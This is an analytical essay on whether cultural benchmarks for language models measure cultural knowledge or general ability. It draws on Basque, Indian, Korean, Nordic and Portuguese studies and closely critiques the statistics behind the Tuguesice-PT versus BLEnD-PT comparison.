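Some 2026 results on cultural tests rank models in a different order from general tests, which would not happen if the cultural tests measured only general ability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists scores on two general benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on both, 87.6 to 63.8 and 94.2 to 84.0. On *PUMA*, a cultural test, the older Gemini model is ahead, 72.3% to 61.7%.

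On the same test, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at reading the text in a document, 88% to 80%. Gemini led on the pictures that call for knowledge of Poland, by 70% to 62% on history and culture and 72% to 62% on geography and the environment. This makes it less likely that Gemini's lead comes from greater general ability or from Opus 4.7 handling images badly. The evidence is not conclusive, because recognising a building is a different skill from reading a page.

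*MSQA* scores also diverge from general benchmark scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are nearly level on the two general benchmarks, with 80.6 and 80.8 on one and 94.3 and 91.3 on the other. On *MSQA*, Gemini leads in all eleven languages, by 4 to 31 points. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on both general benchmarks, but its average *MSQA* score across the eleven languages fell from about 53 to 47.

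These reversals are evidence against the strongest form of the web argument, in which every model has the same knowledge of public cultural facts. They are weaker evidence that the tests detect a cultural trait. Gemini, a general model, may be better at recalling obscure facts of every kind, and would then outrank a model that a national team had carefully adapted. The companies' models also differ in size, training text and willingness to answer, and published scores do not show which of these differences produced a given gap.

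## Models trained for a culture compared with general models

Comparing an adapted model with its base model removes most of the differences that make published scores hard to interpret. The two have the same size and design, and the adapted model was trained on everything the base model was, so if their scores on a cultural test differ, the extra training is the likely cause. The clearest published pairs are for Basque, and their results don't fit the web argument well.

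### A trivia test that separated the models

*BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions collected from public Basque sources. About half are on the Basque Country and half on global topics, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Each question has three options and exists in both Basque and English. One asks where Julian Retegi, a champion of the Basque sport of pelota, was born, and the options are the villages of Areso, Eratsun and Eraso.

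They used these questions to compare three sizes of Llama 2 with Latxa, a family of models made by training Llama 2 further on Basque text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after that training. (7B means 7 billion parameters.)

| Model size | Local, in English | Global, in English | Local, in Basque | Global, in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.54 → 47.72 | 64.34 → 53.26 | 34.90 → 49.45 | 37.08 → 50.79 |
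| 13B | 43.61 → 56.60 | 70.36 → 67.47 | 34.09 → 60.24 | 43.77 → 65.47 |
| 70B | 49.15 → 62.61 | 77.68 → 73.62 | 37.39 → 64.85 | 54.22 → 72.24 |

Scores rose most on the Basque version, but much of that gain comes from the models reading Basque better, since their scores on global questions rose too. The English version largely removes this effect, and its scores rose on local questions but fell on global ones. With roughly 2,400 local questions, the margin of error on each gap is about 3 points, so even the smallest local gain, 6 points for the 7B model, is well outside it.

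Random guessing would score 33%, so these figures understate the change. If the largest model guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer, the share of local answers it got right without guessing rose from about 24% to about 44%.

Branco and colleagues object to the local names in this dataset, and it consists of the kind of trivia they criticise. But knowing that a question is about the Basque Country doesn't help anyone choose between three Basque villages. The extra training text also came mostly from the web, and the largest part of it was news. Web trivia therefore separated two models that were both trained on web text, because one was trained on much more of the Basque part.

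Leaked questions could also explain the result, because a crawl of Basque websites could have picked up the original quiz. Etxaniz and colleagues searched for some of the questions word for word and found no copies. The fall in the global scores is further evidence against a leak, which should have helped with the global questions too because both halves of the dataset came from the same sources.

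Many of the local facts are also hard to find. Etxaniz and colleagues took 50 local questions that both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus got wrong and looked for the answers online. They found no correct answer for 16, and another 20 took several searches or a search in Basque. BertaQA therefore includes facts that get little coverage on the web, and models are most likely to differ on these. Some of them are barely cultural, such as the year a reservoir opened or the broadcast time of a television programme. The test shows that Latxa answers questions about the Basque Country more accurately, but such knowledge is only part of what Branco and colleagues mean by alignment.

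### General models rise and fall together

Scores for general models fit the web argument much better. Etxaniz and colleagues tested 20 of them in English and report a correlation of 0.844 between local and global scores. They reasoned that a model whose training text favoured Basque topics would do relatively well on the local half. They found no such model, and concluded that developers' training recipes probably balance global and local knowledge in about the same way.

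The correlation of 0.844 is too low because it counts the table's row for random guessing as a model. Without that row, the 20 models' scores correlate at about 0.95. A ministry choosing among general models could therefore rank them almost as well with the global questions as with the local ones.

The adapted models do not follow this pattern. Yi 6B, a general model, scored 73.2% on the global questions, almost the same as the largest Latxa model. But it scored only 44.3% on the local questions, while Latxa scored 62.6%. A straight line fitted to the general models' scores predicts a local score of about 46% for a model with Latxa's global score. Latxa is 17 points above that line, while every general model is within about 7 points of it.

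The same questions can measure mostly general ability in one group of models and local knowledge in another. Even if general models' scores on a cultural test correlate highly with their general ability, the test may still be able to measure cultural knowledge, because those models may not differ much in how well they know the culture relative to everything else. The argument that models learn the same material from the web describes general models fairly well, but further training on local text could still change a model's score.

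Basque is a favourable case for adaptation. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) note that Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, contains about a thousand times less Basque than English. Llama had probably been trained on little of the Basque web, so new Basque text could add a lot. The same amount of new text may add less when adapting a model to French or Portuguese, because the base model has already been trained on far more text in those languages.

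### Which training text adds local knowledge

Sainz and colleagues repeated the adaptation with the newer Llama 3.1. The 70B model's local score rose from 53.5% to 77.7% in Basque and from 57.0% to 74.7% in English. This time the global scores also rose, by 3 to 4 points. On the local questions in Basque, the adapted model beat GPT-4o, which scored 74.8%, and came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 80.5%, but it scored below both on the global questions.

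They also trained 17 new 8B models on different combinations of text. One ingredient was a collection of 4.3 million Basque documents. Another was a set of instructions and answers that Llama had generated in English and a Basque model had translated. Three of the models, all tested in Basque, show what each ingredient did:

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Basque grammar | Local questions | Global questions |
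|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 45.0% | 67.1% |
| With translated Basque instructions | 83.7% | 43.0% | 69.6% |
| With Basque documents | 92.7% | 66.3% | 73.9% |

Training on the translated instructions improved the model's grammar considerably but had no measurable effect on its knowledge of the Basque Country, while training on the documents improved both. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, which cultural tests usually lack. It shows that training on text about the place raises scores on the local questions, and that the gain doesn't come only from better command of the language.

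Sainz and colleagues also asked Basque speakers which models they preferred. Over 14 days, about 1,680 people wrote their own prompts, compared two models' answers to each, and recorded 12,890 preferences. The team converted these into ratings like those used in chess. The original 8B model was rated 722 and the version trained on Basque documents and English instructions was rated 1,038, so the trained version would win about 69% of their direct comparisons, leaving ties aside.

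BertaQA was among the benchmarks that best matched these preferences. Its local questions predicted the ranking about as well in English as in Basque, while English benchmarks on average had no significant correlation with the ranking. This is some evidence that models with higher local trivia scores tend to give answers that Basque speakers prefer. But participants chose what to ask about, and the models trained without Basque documents also wrote worse Basque. Participants rated content and language separately, and the adapted model won on both, but it is hard to ignore bad grammar when judging content.

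### Training on cultural examples without new facts

Sahu and colleagues labelled cultural material in training data and tested whether those labels could improve a model. They used Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and a set of instructions translated from English into 66 other languages.

In one experiment, researchers further trained a finished version of Tiny Aya on only the items labelled cultural, about 475,000 of 3.1 million. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, the test of acceptable behaviour, but fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, the test of everyday facts, and by 5 on school mathematics.

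In the other, they started from a version of Tiny Aya without instruction training and trained it on all 3.1 million items. They did this twice, once with the plain text and once with markers for culture, place, topic and task. The markers came between the prompt and the answer, and the team randomly left many of them out. The model trained with markers scored 8.0 points higher on NormAd than the one trained without them, but 1.0 point lower on BLEnD.

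The two experiments started from different models, so the gains of 0.2 and 8.0 are not a direct comparison of the methods. The experiment with markers is better controlled, because both of its models learned from the same text. Markers may help a model recognise that a question depends on the country, which is useful on NormAd, but they can't teach it what people in Ethiopia eat for breakfast if the text doesn't mention it. A working test of facts should therefore show no gain, as BLEnD did, but so would a test that couldn't detect differences in cultural knowledge.

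The benefit of markers may not be specific to culture, since they also raised scores by 2.3 points on a general academic test and by 6 points on a test of social bias.

### Indian models and their base models

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six models built for India with six global ones in *Fluent but Foreign*. To test knowledge, they used the 46 questions on India and 20 on the United States from an early release of CulturalBench. One question was which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). They put each question to each model 120 times, with the options in every possible order. All 12 models did better on the questions about the United States than on those about India.

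Three of the global models served as base models for four of the Indian ones:

| Base model and Indian model | Questions on India | Questions on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the Indian questions, by just 3 points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training does not reliably add knowledge of Indian culture and may displace what a model had already learned.

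There are too few questions to support the second half of that conclusion. Each of the 46 questions is worth about 2 points, so Sarvam-M's fall amounts to a single question. Agarwal and colleagues mark all four changes on India as statistically significant, but their tests must have counted repeated answers to the same question as separate observations. Asking each question 120 times gives a precise score for those 46 questions but little evidence of how the models would do on others. At Sarvam-M's level, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,000 different questions per model.

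The difference was larger on NormAd. When a scenario named only the country, Sarvam-M was right 35% of the time on India, barely above chance, compared with 61% for Mistral. With 29 Indian scenarios, that 26-point drop is only just outside the margin of error for two separate samples of that size. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral labelled this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M labelled it acceptable. The other pairs showed no comparable drop.

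These pairs are also less closely matched than the Basque ones. Developers of Indian models often start from a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, and add their own instruction training. Agarwal and colleagues compared each Indian model with the instruction-tuned version of its base model and marked replies in an invalid format as wrong. An Indian model could therefore lose points because its developers had trained it less well to answer multiple-choice questions.

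Even so, the way these models were trained gives good reason to expect little gain. Agarwal and colleagues read the models' technical reports and found that almost every developer had relied on instructions translated from English, or on very little local text. The makers of Airavata and Gajendra, for example, used machine translation. In the Basque experiment, translated instructions improved a model's grammar but left its local knowledge unchanged. The Indian models may have been trained in much the same way, with a similar result.

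### National models of unknown size

Governments often care more about whether a home-grown model beats the best foreign one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, tested ten models on 787 questions in six languages, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. On the 145 Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 87.59% and HyperClovaX, made by the Korean company Naver, scored 71.72%.

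Neither company has disclosed its model's size, so nobody can say how much of the 16-point gap comes from size and how much from training text. Larger models usually retain more of their training text, so a Korean company's model could score lower than a bigger one even if the company chose its text well. GPT-4o is still the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers about Korea, but the gap doesn't show that Korean training failed or that the test can't detect its effects.

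The models' scores in the other five languages allow a rough adjustment for general ability. Chae and colleagues also tested two later models, shown in the last two rows.

| Model | Size | Korean questions | Average of the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | Undisclosed | 87.6% | 89.5% |
| HyperClovaX (Korea) | Undisclosed | 71.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral Large (France) | 123B | 57.2% | 79.9% |
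| Qwen2 (China) | 72B | 55.9% | 82.6% |
| Exaone 3.5 (Korea) | 32B | 75.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 70B | 73.0% | 81.0% |

HyperClovaX did worse than Mistral Large and Qwen2 in the other languages but beat both by more than 14 points in Korean. Exaone matched a Llama model more than twice its size. Only these two Korean models scored higher on Korean questions than on the rest, so the test did detect a Korean advantage, although it is easy to miss because GPT-4o was ahead of them. The advantage may reflect command of the language as much as knowledge of the country, since the questions were in Korean and had no English version.

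Chae and colleagues ran a broader test of whether models do better in their home language. Models averaged 77.3% at home and 65.0% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). This is weak evidence in either direction because there were only ten home scores and the questions were much harder for some countries than for others. Eight of the ten models scored above 90% on the American questions.

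### Matched pairs in Thai and Norwegian

The same study compares two adapted models with their base models, and neither adapted model scored higher. Typhoon, a Thai adaptation of Llama 3 8B, scored 45.8% on the Thai questions, and Llama scored 47.1%. An adaptation for the Nordic languages scored 61.4% on the Norwegian questions, and Llama scored 62.4%. With 227 Thai questions and 101 Norwegian ones, the margins of error for these differences are about 9 and 13 points, so either test could have missed a useful gain.

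The Nordic model scored only 1 point lower than Llama in Norwegian, but 9 to 25 points lower in each of the other five languages. The adaptation seems to have damaged the model in general while preserving its ability in Norwegian, or partly making up for the loss there. Most of Typhoon's scores stayed within a few points of Llama's, so it doesn't show this pattern.

Native speakers also rated the fluency and cultural alignment of the models' answers to questions about the speakers' own customs, on a scale from 1 to 5. In Thai, Typhoon scored far higher than Llama for fluency (3.0 against 1.0) but no higher for cultural alignment (3.0 against 3.5). The Nordic model scored lower than Llama on both. These ratings suggest that the lack of gaps between the models on the multiple-choice questions was due to the models and not only the test, though only two Thai and two Norwegian speakers took part.

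### Greek, Polish, Swedish and French

Most other recent comparisons are less direct because they do not compare an adapted model with its own base. Zhang and colleagues compared each of five adapted models with the average of general models in the same language. All five did better than that average on cultural questions in the local language relative to English. After they removed the effect of general proficiency, the two Greek models and the Polish one still had an advantage, but the Persian and Arabic ones did not. They suggest that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved language proficiency in Persian and Arabic.

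Comparing how well a model uses its knowledge in two languages can't fully show whether it has learned new facts about a culture. A model that learned many new facts about Iran and could recall them equally well in Persian and English would show no gain on this measure. BertaQA's English questions would detect that kind of learning.

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) tests models on people and events that often get little attention outside Sweden. Further training on Swedish text generally improved recall of these facts, though the models also lost some they had previously recalled. Smaller models with more Swedish in their training did about as well as a multilingual model three times their size. This extends the Basque finding to a language with far more text online.

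*MSQA* compares two small models of the same listed size. CroissantLLM, which its developers trained with an emphasis on French, answered 13.1% of questions correctly, and the general model Qwen3 answered 3.6%. The models come from different developers and share no base model, so any of the many differences in how they were built could explain the gap. Both scores are also low enough to show that the questions were too hard for models of this size.

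### Blind test or unchanged model

The pairs above suggest that adapted models fail to beat their base models partly because the tests miss what they learned and partly because some of them learned nothing relevant. The Indian and Norwegian tests have samples too small to detect modest gains. But BertaQA, an ordinary trivia test, detected a large gain when developers had added a lot of local text, and no gain when they had added only translated instructions.

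Agarwal and colleagues' writing study provides the independent evidence that a known-groups comparison needs for the Indian models. They asked 115 people in India to write short essays on a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

Sarvam-M's suggestions are evidence that it had not become much more Indian in ways that CulturalBench missed. For food and public figures, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It usually suggested Diwali as a festival, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom.

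Agarwal and colleagues also measured how closely the essays resembled those that Indians wrote unaided. Average similarity was 0.575 for essays written with Sarvam-M and 0.559 for those written with GPT-4o. The difference was small and just statistically significant. Telling Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but it still described them in tourist-brochure language such as "spices that tell a story".

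This favours the view that Sarvam-M is not much better aligned, and so weakens any case against CulturalBench based on its failure to separate Sarvam-M from Mistral. However, the study compared Sarvam-M with GPT-4o, not with Mistral. Adaptation might have made Sarvam-M considerably more Indian than Mistral, its base model, and still left it close to GPT-4o.

The survey results partly fill that gap by comparing Sarvam-M with Mistral, the model it was adapted from. On 94 questions where Indian and American opinion differ, Sarvam-M's answers were closer to American opinion than to Indian, and they leaned further toward American opinion than Mistral's did. Mistral was also closer to India than Sarvam-M was on a map of national values based on the World Values Survey. These results again show no sign that adaptation helped.

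CulturalBench tests factual knowledge, which neither the essays nor the surveys measure. Sarvam-M clearly has some knowledge of Indian dishes and celebrities, since it suggested them once it had information about who was writing. It could have learned hundreds more facts about India and still suggested pizza when it had no information about the writer's country. The writing study therefore makes it unlikely that CulturalBench missed a large change in Sarvam-M's default assumptions, but 46 questions can't rule out a modest gain in its factual knowledge.

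## The Portuguese experiment

Branco and colleagues present an experiment as proof that better questions can distinguish models that the usual questions cannot. Like the Basque study, it compares adapted models with their base models, but it uses two datasets about the same country. The team wrote Tuguesice-PT to its own guidelines and built BLEnD-PT the way Myung and colleagues built BLEnD. If the adapted models outperform their base models only on Tuguesice-PT, the design of the questions should be the reason.

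### How the team wrote Tuguesice-PT

Tuguesice-PT has 327 questions in Portuguese, each with one short accepted answer. Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 independently proposed the questions, and a separate team removed duplicates and checked the rest against the guidelines. Branco, Silva and colleagues report in *Beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, the poster for their paper, that the students proposed 1,054 question-answer pairs and that two adjudicators reviewed 500 of them. If the 327 questions all came from those 500, the adjudicators rejected about a third.

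The students worked from 15 guidelines. Seven concern wording. A question must be short, factual and answerable without further context, with a single correct answer that is neither a list nor a yes or no. These rules exclude the generalisations that Branco and colleagues dislike in BLEnD, and the adjudicators rejected a question about the main form of public transport in large cities because it has several defensible answers. Other guidelines ask for European Portuguese, no stereotypes or slang, and facts at least three years old. The ones that matter most for the experiment are these:

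| Guideline | Accepted example | Rejected example |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal knows the answer | Who was the first king? | Who founded the newspaper Diário de Notícias? |
| The question does not name Portugal, and avoids proper names | In what year did the republican revolution take place? | Which Portuguese city is known as the "Venice of Portugal"? |
| Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models get it wrong | The year of the first legislative elections after the dictatorship | Who is the athlete known as the "black panther"? |
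| The answer differs in other Portuguese-speaking countries | When was the most recent democratic regime established? | The name of the dictatorship that ruled for most of the 20th century |

The last rule makes it clear when a model answers for the wrong country. Portugal became a republic in 1910 and Brazil in 1889, so a model that answers for Brazil gives a different year. The rejected question about the dictatorship would not work as well, because both countries had a regime called the Estado Novo.

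Branco and colleagues left "culture" undefined so that the students would supply their own idea of it. Some of the accepted examples are odd by the team's own standards. One is about how long a bus takes from Lisbon to Porto, although the team had complained that the height of Portuguese apartment buildings is not culture. The example about the capital of stone soup (Almeirim, a town known for the dish) is closer to what an insider might care about.

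Most of the published examples ask for encyclopedic facts. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (Silva, Gomes and Branco, 2026), which presents a leaderboard for Portuguese models, lists the topics as society, geography, history, politics, cuisine and sports, and gives "What is the longest bridge?" as a sample question. The web covers Portugal's first king and the year of its republican revolution about as well as it covers anything about the country. The full dataset is not public, so the examples may not be typical, but they suggest that Tuguesice-PT asks about material that is widely available on the web without saying which country is meant.

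The guidelines make this result almost inevitable. If everyone raised in Portugal knows a fact, it is probably on many web pages, and a large chatbot can probably state it correctly. The question therefore has to be misleading for the chatbot to fail, and leaving out the country is an easy way to do that. On a few questions, the chatbot may get a detail wrong instead. Portugal elected a constituent assembly in 1975 and its first ordinary parliament in 1976, so a chatbot could answer the election question incorrectly even if it assumes the right country.

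Branco and colleagues do not report how Portuguese people score. The claim that anyone raised in Portugal knows the answers therefore rests on the judgment of the students and the adjudicators.

### How BLEnD-PT compares with the original

To build BLEnD-PT, the team machine-translated some of the BLEnD questions, corrected the translations by hand and had the adjudicators supply the answers. Its 232 questions presumably name Portugal, because the BLEnD procedure puts the country's name into every template.

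The original BLEnD accepts any respondent's answer, but Branco and colleagues say their scorer checks for "the gold answer", which suggests that each question has only one accepted answer. That works for a question like "Who was the first king?", but a question about what young people drink in nightclubs can have several correct answers.

In BLEnD's own data, an average of 3.16 out of five respondents gave the most popular answer. If Portuguese people disagree about as much, and the adjudicators always chose the most popular answer, an ordinary Portuguese person would match their choice on roughly 63% of the questions. The best model in the experiment scored 55%. BLEnD-PT may therefore leave models little room to score higher because its questions have several good answers, whether or not the web covers them.

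### Models, prompts and scoring

The team tested seven models. Gervásio 70B and Gervásio 8B are adapted to European Portuguese, and the Llama models of the same sizes are their base models. The other three are Mistral 24B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Sabiá 7B, which is adapted to Brazilian Portuguese.

Each model answered every question twice, once with a plain prompt that contained only the question and once with a country-named prompt, which Branco and colleagues call the "oracle". Before the question, the country-named prompt told the model to assume that it was a Portuguese person born and raised in Portugal, and that the question was about Portugal and its culture. It also told the model to use the grammar and vocabulary of Portugal, and gave the euro as the currency.

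Replies could be up to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and counted as correct if they contained the accepted answer, ignoring capital letters. This scoring rule is simple, but crude for questions that leave out the country. For example, if the question is "What is the capital?", the reply "Brasília in Brazil and Lisbon in Portugal" would get full credit because it contains "Lisbon", even though it doesn't assume Portugal. A reply asking which country the user means would get no credit, the same as "Brasília". Branco and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers, so we can't tell how many assumed Brazil, how many asked for clarification and how many came from a lack of knowledge.

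The rule is also stricter about wording than the original BLEnD scorer. Myung and colleagues removed accents in languages such as Spanish and reduced words to their basic forms in highly inflected languages, so that small variations would not count as errors. Under the rule used here, a plural can fail to match a singular. This probably lowers scores more on BLEnD-PT, where answers are often ordinary nouns, than on Tuguesice-PT, where many are years or names.

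### The results and the case built on them

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, plain | Tuguesice-PT, country named | BLEnD-PT, plain | BLEnD-PT, country named in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.78 | 77.68 | 55.17 | 54.74 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.76 | 60.86 | 51.72 | 53.45 |
| Llama 70B | 25.69 | 63.30 | 50.00 | 51.29 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.60 | 57.19 | 43.97 | 46.98 |
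| Gervásio 8B | 11.31 | 38.53 | 41.81 | 42.67 |
| Llama 8B | 9.79 | 40.37 | 40.52 | 43.97 |
| Sabiá 7B | 7.95 | 27.83 | 19.83 | 31.03 |

Branco and colleagues make three arguments from these scores. The main one is that Tuguesice-PT separates adapted models from their base models better than BLEnD-PT does. With plain prompts, Gervásio 70B leads Llama 70B by 14.07 points on Tuguesice-PT but by only 1.72 on BLEnD-PT. For the 8B models, the lead is 1.52 points on Tuguesice-PT and 1.29 on BLEnD-PT.

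They also argue that Tuguesice-PT should remain useful for longer than BLEnD-PT as models improve, because the best plain score on it is 39.76%, compared with 55.17% on BLEnD-PT.

Their last argument is that the country-named prompt raises scores by 20 to 42 points on Tuguesice-PT but hardly changes them on BLEnD-PT. They put the BLEnD-PT rise at 0 to 3 points, which leaves out Sabiá's gain of 11. They find Gemini's results especially informative. Gemini gains nothing from the prompt on BLEnD-PT, which might suggest that its alignment with Portugal can't be improved, but its 42-point gain on Tuguesice-PT shows that it can.

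The models' plain scores span similar ranges on the two datasets, 32 points on Tuguesice-PT and 35 on BLEnD-PT. The BLEnD-PT range depends heavily on Sabiá, and without that model the ranges are 30 and 15 points. Spread alone is not evidence of a cultural difference, so the evidence comes mostly from the matched pairs.

### How many questions lie behind each gap

The percentages convert exactly into numbers of correct answers. For two models with scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the usual 95% interval for the gap is

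(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

| Plain prompts | Gervásio | Llama | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuguesice-PT, 70B | 130 of 327 | 84 of 327 | 14.1 | 7 to 21 |
| Tuguesice-PT, 8B | 37 of 327 | 32 of 327 | 1.5 | −3 to 6 |
| BLEnD-PT, 70B | 120 of 232 | 116 of 232 | 1.7 | −7 to 11 |
| BLEnD-PT, 8B | 97 of 232 | 94 of 232 | 1.3 | −8 to 10 |

Only the first gap is clearly different from zero. The others come down to five, four and three questions.

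These intervals treat the two models' answers as independent because the team has not published results for each question. A paired comparison would usually be more precise, but the totals limit how much it could change the result. In the case least favourable to Gervásio 70B, the two models never answered the same question correctly, so only Gervásio was right on 130 questions and only Llama on 84. A split that uneven would still arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

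For the 8B models, the evidence of a real difference would be strongest if Gervásio correctly answered every question Llama did and five more. Even then, the gap would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because two equally good models would split those five questions 5–0 one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. The BLEnD-PT gaps would be even further from significance.

The argument also depends on the 70B gap being larger on Tuguesice-PT than on BLEnD-PT. The difference between the two gaps is about 12 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 24, so it is probably real but could be anything from trivial to very large. The BLEnD-PT results are also consistent with a lead of up to 11 points for Gervásio.

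The 8B models don't support the claim that Tuguesice-PT separates adapted models better, since their gap is practically the same on both datasets. Both models score close to zero on Tuguesice-PT, which leaves less room for a gap. But if adaptation had raised the odds of a correct answer as much at 8B as it did at 70B, Gervásio 8B would have answered about 56 questions correctly, not 37. The statistical evidence for the new guidelines therefore comes from a single pair of models.

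### What happens when the prompt names Portugal

Gervásio 70B leads Llama 70B by 14.1 points on Tuguesice-PT, but the lead disappears when the prompt names the country. Llama 70B then answers 207 questions correctly and Gervásio 70B answers 199, which puts Llama ahead by 2.4 points, a shift of 16.5. Llama also leads at the smaller size, by 132 to 126. The margin of error on each of Llama's leads is about 7 points, so neither shows that Llama has more knowledge of Portugal, but these results also give no sign that Gervásio has more.

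Naming Portugal in the prompt removed Gervásio 70B's advantage over Llama, which should not have happened if adaptation had taught Gervásio facts about Portugal that Llama lacked. Llama evidently had the facts but did not apply them, since it answered at least 123 questions correctly only when the prompt named Portugal.

Dividing each model's plain score by its country-named score gives a rough estimate of the share of its usable knowledge about Portugal that it applies when the country isn't named. This assumes that naming the country doesn't make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

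| Model | Correct, plain | Correct, country named | Share applied unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 130 | 199 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 117 | 254 | 46% |
| Llama 70B | 84 | 207 | 41% |
| Gervásio 8B | 37 | 126 | 29% |
| Sabiá 7B | 26 | 91 | 29% |
| Mistral 24B | 51 | 187 | 27% |
| Llama 8B | 32 | 132 | 24% |

Gervásio 70B stands out here, though it still fails to use about a third of its knowledge. Mistral's results show that a score from plain prompts is a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Mistral gets fewer than two-thirds as many correct answers as Llama 70B with plain prompts, but nine-tenths as many when the prompt names Portugal.

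The country-named prompt also asks for Portuguese vocabulary and describes a person. These additions may explain why Sabiá gained 11 points on BLEnD-PT, where the questions already name Portugal. A correct answer given in Brazilian vocabulary would not match the accepted answer, and the instructions may also have led the model to reply in a form the scorer could recognise. The other models gained at most 3.5 points on BLEnD-PT, so the additions are unlikely to account for gains of 20 to 42 points on Tuguesice-PT.

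When the questions name the country, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 77.68% on Tuguesice-PT, far above its 55% on BLEnD-PT. The Llama 70B, Gervásio 70B and Mistral models also do better on Tuguesice-PT than on BLEnD-PT when both name the country. For these models, the new dataset contains the easier facts. It seems to leave more room for improvement only because its plain questions don't name the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without its reasoning mode and was far from the strongest model available in 2026, so current models may already be close to the ceiling on Tuguesice-PT when the questions name the country.

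These results support the web argument's premise of shared knowledge well for models of the same size but poorly for models in general. Large models can generally supply the facts in Tuguesice-PT, and an adapted model gets about as many right as its base model. But when the prompt names the country, scores range from 28% to 78%, a wider range than with plain prompts, and mostly rise with model size.

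But the results suggest that a test can still tell models apart when they have the same knowledge. Gervásio 70B and Llama 70B seem to know public facts equally well, yet their scores on a test of those facts differed by 14 points because the questions didn't specify a country and the model had to assume one. The advantage in the Basque study was different, since the adapted models did better on questions whose wording already pointed to the Basque Country.

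### The comparison that is missing

Two things could have made Tuguesice-PT better at separating the 70B models: its choice of facts, or the missing country. To tell them apart, a researcher would need both sets of facts in both forms. The experiment provides three of the four combinations:

| Gervásio 70B's lead over Llama 70B | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Tuguesice-PT facts | 14.1 points | −2.4 points |
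| BLEnD-PT facts | Not tested | 1.7 points |

When both datasets name the country, Tuguesice-PT separates the models no better than BLEnD-PT. This suggests that leaving out the country mattered most and that the choice of facts contributed little. The team could settle this by deleting "in Portugal" from the 232 BLEnD-PT questions and running the models again. If Gervásio then led by 10 or 15 points, even translated questions from the much-criticised BLEnD could tell the models apart.

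The same table weakens the argument based on the prompt that names the country. BLEnD-PT's questions already name the country, so naming it again could hardly change a model's score, whatever facts the questions covered. The lack of a gain from the prompt is therefore not evidence that the facts are stereotyped or too common on the web, though Branco and colleagues are right that BLEnD-PT cannot be used to find out what a model assumes by default.

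Naming the country is also only one of the differences between the datasets.

| | Tuguesice-PT | BLEnD-PT |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Left out | Named in the question |
| Source of questions | Students in Portugal | Translated from a pool written for other countries |
| Selection against chatbots | Yes, as an ideal | No |
| Typical answer | A year, number or name | A habit, food or activity |
| Several defensible answers | Excluded by the guidelines | Common |
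| Same answer in Brazil | Excluded by the guidelines | Possible |

Selecting questions that chatbots get wrong could by itself create a gap between models. Suppose ChatGPT, Llama and Gervásio each answer 40% of the students' draft questions correctly, but Llama's correct answers overlap more with ChatGPT's than Gervásio's do. Llama gets 70% of the questions that ChatGPT answers correctly and 20% of the rest, while Gervásio gets 55% and 30%. If the students drop every question that ChatGPT answers correctly, Llama's score falls to 20% and Gervásio's to 30%.

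The real effect was probably smaller, because the guideline was only an ideal and Gemini answered 117 of the final questions with a plain prompt. We also do not know how much Llama's errors resemble ChatGPT's. But the students would have tried their questions without naming Portugal and tended to keep those that a general model answers for the wrong country. The questions were not selected against Gervásio's errors in the same way. A fair experiment would choose the questions without looking at any model's answers, or at least compare the gap on drafts that ChatGPT got right with the gap on those it got wrong.

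Answer format could also affect the results, because a scorer that searches for an exact string will recognise "1910" more reliably than a description of a Christmas meal. Random marking errors on BLEnD-PT would shrink a real gap between the models. But marking errors cannot explain why Gervásio's lead on Tuguesice-PT disappears when the prompt names Portugal, because the accepted answers are the same in both conditions.

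### Whether the models were known to differ

Branco and colleagues rely on training history as evidence that Gervásio is more Portuguese than Llama. *Advancing Generative AI for Portuguese with Open Decoder Gervásio PT* (2024), which they cite for the Gervásio models, describes an older 7B model built on Llama 2. The developers' pages describe the models that Branco and colleagues tested.

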